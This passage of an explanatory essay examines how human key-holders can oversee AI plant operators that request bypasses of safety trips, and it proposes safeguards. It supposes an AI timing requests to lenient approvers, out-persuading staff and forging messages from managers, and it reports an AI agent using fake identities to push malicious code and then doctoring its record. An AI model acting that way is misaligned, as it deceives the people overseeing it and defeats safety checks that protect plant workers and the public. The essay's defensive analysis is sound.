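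Voting therefore saves production and also weakens the motive to bypass the trip. It gives people more reason to take trips seriously, too, because a larger share of them are real.

With three sensors instead of one, staff in the example would repair about 4.5 sensor faults a year instead of 1.5, and they would have to bypass the faulty sensor during each repair. During a bypass, the logic should trip the plant if either remaining sensor detects danger. This makes a spurious trip more likely, but if the logic required both sensors to agree, one more failure could disable the trip. A rotary switch that can disconnect only one sensor at a time would prevent anyone from bypassing two by mistake.

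## The people who would hold the bypass key

A hardwired switch leaves the decision to bypass a trip with the key-holder, the person authorized to make the bypass by hand. That person may work to the same production targets as the AI operator. Supervisors made the bypass themselves at Gramercy and allowed one at Sterigenics, so a rule that only supervisors may bypass a safeguard would have made no difference in either accident. The Rotterdam refinery nevertheless adopted much the same rule after its fire.

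A key-holder also gets more criticism for refusing a bypass than for agreeing to one, at least until there is an accident. If they refuse and the sensor turns out to be faulty, everyone can see how much production the plant lost, but nobody asks about an approved bypass when nothing goes wrong. An AI operator scored on uptime could make this worse by learning which key-holder agrees most readily and timing its requests for that person's shifts.

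Even a key-holder who resists the pressure to bypass a trip has to find out whether the trip is false, and may get most of their information about the plant from the AI.

### A request at three in the morning

Suppose a high-pressure trip stops a reactor at night. The AI operator reports that the trip's sensor is faulty, because it showed 4.0 bar while the control system's sensor showed 2.8. It asks the key-holder to bypass the trip so the plant can restart before a technician replaces the sensor.

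The report could be wrong without any attempt to deceive. In the simulated fault described earlier, the control sensor read 1.2 bar too low and the trip was right. Because the two sensors disagree, the key-holder needs a third reading to tell which one is wrong. A reading taken now, after the pressure has fallen, would still reveal a constant error. If a mechanical gauge on the vessel and the trip's sensor both read 1.5 bar and the control sensor reads 0.3, the control sensor is faulty and the key-holder should not bypass the trip.

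| What the key-holder needs | In this case | What could take it away |
|---|---|---|
| A separate instrument | A mechanical gauge with its own connection to the vessel | Reading the gauge's value from a screen that the AI can change |
| Time | Perhaps half an hour to reach the gauge and compare the readings | A process that spoils or sets while it stands still |
| Competence | Knowing that a blocked vent can raise the pressure too, so a sensor fault is only one explanation | Years of watching the AI run the plant |
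| Freedom to refuse | Authority to leave the plant down until morning without asking a manager | A bonus that depends on output |

By the earlier figures, one trip in 21 is real, and overriding a real one brings an expected loss of $10 million. If refusing the bypass would cost $100,000 in extra downtime, the bypass is worth the risk only when the chance of real danger is below 1%. That chance starts at nearly 5%, so to justify a bypass the key-holder needs evidence that is about five times as likely after a false trip as after a real one.

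An AI operator that blamed the sensor after every trip would provide no evidence, because its report would be the same whether the trip was real or false. If it blamed the sensor after every false trip and a third of the real ones, the chance of danger would fall only to about 1.6%. A gauge check that cleared every false trip, and wrongly cleared one real trip in 50, would lower it to about 0.1%. Walking over to check the gauge is therefore more informative than a long explanation from the AI.

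### How readily people accept a machine's diagnosis

People often rely too heavily on automated advice and discount information that contradicts it, a tendency researchers call automation bias. A key-holder might approve a bypass because of the AI's wrong diagnosis, or miss a danger because the AI gave no warning. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, writing about AI in nuclear safety reviews, warns that reviewers can take the lack of a warning as evidence that all is well, when the system may be unable to detect the problem.

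The most relevant experiments took place in simulated control rooms. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, had 48 people, mostly students, handle faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. About half of them had an AI that diagnosed the fault and recommended what to do. This group reacted 61% faster on average in one scenario and 76% faster in another, with no clear difference in a third. But they gave worse answers when the experimenters interrupted them with questions about the state of the plant. The researchers suspect that the people with the AI relied on it and learned less about the plant than those who worked through the written procedure.

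That loss of awareness is not well established. Questionnaires after each scenario showed no difference between the groups, and *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) reports that AI support increased awareness in a related experiment with 47 participants. The speed could be a problem in itself, though. In one of the formaldehyde scenarios, the AI first identified a control valve as the cause and found the real fault, in the nitrogen supply, ten seconds later. Someone who acted on the first message would have been addressing the wrong fault.

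Medical studies measure the effect of wrong advice more directly. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes a test in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judged whether patients would soon need urgent care. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%, while the most inaccurate ones made it more than 100% worse, even when the accompanying data did not support the prediction. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, cites a meta-analysis of clinical studies in which wrong advice had a smaller effect, making a wrong judgment 26% more likely. The paper also reports mixed findings on whether time pressure makes automation bias worse.

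Training seems to help. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft and then gave them advice that was sometimes wrong. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9% for members of the public of about the same age. The cadets had also identified more aircraft correctly during practice (77% against 52%), so their skill at recognizing aircraft may matter as much as anything they had learned about AI. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This is the safer mistake for a key-holder, because wrongly refusing to bypass a trip loses production but leaves the trip working.

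Experience with the actual job may matter even more. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Other studies of that kind did find automation bias, but it was much weaker. Many of the remaining studies used online workers who had little reason to check the advice.

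It is still unclear whether more automation leaves control-room operators less able to cope when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend an earlier analysis of 18 studies, in which more automation improved routine work but left people worse at coping when the automation failed. They accept that the analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator and found no such effect. Wickens and colleagues reply that a valve in the plant failed in that test, while the automation kept working. If so, the result is weak evidence about how a key-holder would cope when the AI has made the mistake.

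Licensed operators can misjudge a plant without any help from AI. *Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios* (2018) describes biased decisions by five licensed crews in simulated emergencies that their procedures did not fully cover. The NRC ran three experiments with novices on control-room tasks, then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator. Researchers could do the same with bypass requests, some of them based on a wrong diagnosis, to find out how far results from students apply to licensed operators.

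Plants can make it easier for key holders to check what the AI tells them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected an AI's wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort. Key holders would likely also correct the AI less often if they had to climb three ladders to read a gauge, so the gauge should be near the bypass switch.

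Key-holders also need to learn how their past decisions turned out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned how far to rely on an AI only when told the correct answers. Without that feedback, an AI that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. After each bypass, the technician who tests the suspect sensor should tell the key-holder directly whether it was faulty.

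### An AI that argues for the bypass

A language-model operator could also try to persuade the key-holder. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI and the University of Oxford, compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters. On British policy questions, the AI moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters did. Compared with a neutral chat, AI also raised the average gift to charity from a £1 bonus by about 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

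The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Persuaders who made more factual claims moved opinions more. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both worked about equally well.

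A trained operator should be harder to persuade about a pressure sensor than the study's participants, who were online volunteers discussing politics and had no gauge to check. The AI's advantage was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about the topic, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. Most of the effect on opinions had gone 5 to 10 months later, but that is little help to a key-holder who has to decide within the hour.

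The findings on length suggest a simple precaution, which is to have the AI submit its request on a short form with fixed fields for the instrument, the two readings and the suspected fault, and no way to continue the conversation. The AI might still persuade as well as a good human debater, but it could not make more claims than the key-holder has time to check.

### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, an AI agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer, a real person, to approve the code. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to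 make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

AISI found 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of the 122 test runs, and most came from one agent's sustained effort. AISI had given the agents internet access, turned off the developers' misuse filters, and not forbidden the agents to manipulate people. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task look impossible by permitted means. AISI also cannot be certain when the agents understood they were dealing with real people. The incident shows that a model can take such actions, but it provides no estimate of how often an AI operator would.

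The maintainer was in a better position than many key-holders, because the code was there to inspect and refusing it did not stop a plant. Even so, AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* that the incident led security specialists to warn against approvals that rest on one person's judgment.

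An AI operator would find it hard to invent a colleague in a control room where everybody knows each other, but it might be able to send a message that appeared to come from an instrument contractor or a manager at head office. The key-holder should therefore call the supposed sender on a number from a printed list before accepting such a message as confirmation.

### What the human step adds

Even a fallible key-holder is far better than none. An AI operator with access to bypass commands could disable 200 trips in seconds, while a person who needed ten minutes for each would take more than 33 hours, and someone would probably ask what they were doing. If a person held the key, the AI would also have to request each bypass, and every refusal would give people a reason to look more closely at the AI.

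The form carries the key-holder's name, which may encourage care. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful actions more severely than equally harmful inaction. Failing to object to a software bypass is therefore easier to excuse than turning a key in a cabinet.

This works best when requests are rare, because people who see many confirmation prompts start to approve them without looking. Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company, have both identified this "approval fatigue" as a weakness of human oversight, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who supervised a software agent step by step approved 96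 (40%) of the 238 overreaching actions that prompts showed them. A key-holder who approved unsafe bypasses at the same rate would still stop 60% of them.

Bypass requests may be more frequent than they seem. In the earlier example, a trip with three sensors needs about 4.5 sensor repairs a year. A site with 200 such trips would have about 900 repairs a year, or two to three a day. Microsoft argues that people should review only the uncertain or higher-impact actions of AI agents. A plant could likewise use a simple form when one sensor is out and two still protect the equipment, and require the full check only for requests to disable a whole trip.

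Standing permission for categories of bypass would be riskier than approving each bypass separately. In the initial sample of the permission study, people who wrote rules for the agent in advance blocked about 25 percentage points less overreach than people who approved its actions one at a time. The participants were ordinary users, and plant engineers would probably write better rules. But an AI operator would have more opportunity to find a gap in a rule than in a decision made on the spot.

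### Sites with nobody near the switch

A growing number of industrial sites are unstaffed much of the time. Yggdrasil, a North Sea oil and gas development more than 150 km from the Norwegian coast, will have three platforms controlled from Stavanger. Its operator, Aker BP, plans to start production in 2027. Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil (2026), audited the control room and safety functions in May and described the arrangement as a significant change from traditional operations, with new lines of responsibility.

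Two of the platforms, Munin and Hugin B, will normally be empty. The third, Hugin A, will have a crew for the first few years, but according to Havtil, Aker BP hopes eventually to leave it empty for four weeks out of every six. Aker BP says Munin has no living quarters, lifeboats or helicopter deck, and that people will visit only by ship, in planned campaigns.

The trips on such a platform can act with nobody there, but if one was false and the only bypass switch is on the platform, someone has to go there to use it. If a false trip stopped Hugin A at a random point in a four-week period with no crew aboard, the next crew would arrive two weeks later on average. At the £20,000 an hour in Foord's story, waiting for them would cost about £6.7 million. The company would have a very strong reason to send a ship early or to want a bypass that works from shore.

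A bypass from shore does not meet the definition of human-only authority, because the instruction has to travel to the platform as a signal. Much of the protection would remain if the key were in the onshore control room and used a separate link that the AI could not write to, with a timer in the platform's safety logic. But that link would need the same defences as the safety system. Fitting extra sensors in advance, with two-out-of-three voting, would be a better investment.

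An empty site also has nobody to read the gauge. An article in POWER by a vice-president of Siemens Energy, which supplies Yggdrasil's control systems, describes drones and robots that inspect plants while AI analyses their images. If the AI operator also interpreted those images, the key-holder's second source would not be independent of the operator. A fixed camera that sends its picture of a mechanical gauge straight to the control room would give the key-holder an independent reading.

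The article says human operators should keep final authority, but it also describes an ambition for a "one-button start-up". A person cannot turn a key for each start-up bypass if one button starts the platform. Fixed logic inside the safety system could apply these bypasses and end them after a few seconds, without giving the AI any control over them.

These designs also put fewer people in danger, because fewer work on site. But the transition is not finished. In a separate audit of Munin, Havtil found six breaches of its requirements, including weaknesses in the plans to ensure competent staff and in the checks on safety barriers. Havtil gave Aker BP until 31 August 2026 to explain how it would correct them.

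Some developers of microreactors, which are small enough to deliver by truck, also plan to run them from a distance, perhaps with one crew for several reactors. That crew would know each reactor less well than an on-site crew would. If a microreactor heated a remote settlement, a false trip in winter could also put people at risk, and the key-holder would face a harder choice than one between safety and money. A backup heat source would remove much of the pressure to bypass the trip.

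### Remedies and their costs

Several changes could make key-holders more reliable, though each has a price.

| Remedy | What it improves | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two people must agree | One misled or pressured person is not enough | More staff on every shift and longer stops |
| A key-holder outside production | Refusing costs the key-holder nothing | Cover at all hours, from someone who may know the plant less well |
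| Refusal as the default | The trip stays active when there is doubt | More lost production after false trips |
| Bypass counts sent to a regulator | Outsiders can see a habit developing | Staff may hide bypasses or put off repairs |

Lindfors told ETN that many critical industrial networks already use a two-person rule, in which a second expert checks a change before anyone makes it. He wants the same control for AI, along with a plan for undoing each change. For a trip bypass, how much the second person helps depends on what they look at. Suppose one key-holder misses 10% of unsafe bypass requests. Two who judged independently would both miss only 1%. But if eight of every ten misses came from a false reading on a shared screen, which would mislead both people, they would still both miss about 8%. The second person should therefore read a different instrument and decide before hearing the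 first person's opinion or the AI's.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that nobody who benefits from an AI's output being approved should oversee it. Staffing one independent post day and night takes about five people, or $750,000 a year at $150,000 each, which a large site might afford and a small one could not. An engineer on call would cost much less but take longer to arrive. Supervisors of two neighbouring units could instead hold each other's keys. This costs almost nothing, but they may find it awkward to refuse each other's bypass requests if they depend on each other's goodwill.

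When refusal is the default, the key-holder needs evidence to approve a bypass but can decline one without giving a reason. If the gauge is out of reach or the readings remain unclear, the plant stays down. Managers have to accept the lost production without complaint, even when the sensor turns out to be faulty, or staff will soon learn that refusal is not really the default.

The same paper suggests planting known errors in an AI's output to see whether people catch them. A plant could send each key-holder a false request once a month and stop the exercise before anyone touched the switch. Real demands come once in ten years in the example, so the exercises would give a key-holder far more practice at refusing. The plant would need 29 correct refusals in a row, which would take almost two and a half years, to be 95% confident that the key-holder misses fewer than one in ten false requests.

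If plants had to report bypasses to a regulator, the regulator could spot a habit like Gramercy's before an accident revealed it. If the reports gave only the number of bypasses, staff could improve the figure by not repairing a faulty sensor, since the repair would count as a bypass. Industry representatives feared the same problem with counts of reactor scrams. The reports should instead give the hours each trip spent bypassed and separate whole-trip bypasses from repairs to a single sensor. A contact on the key switch can record those hours automatically, but inspectors would still have to look for jumper wires, which can bypass a trip without the key.
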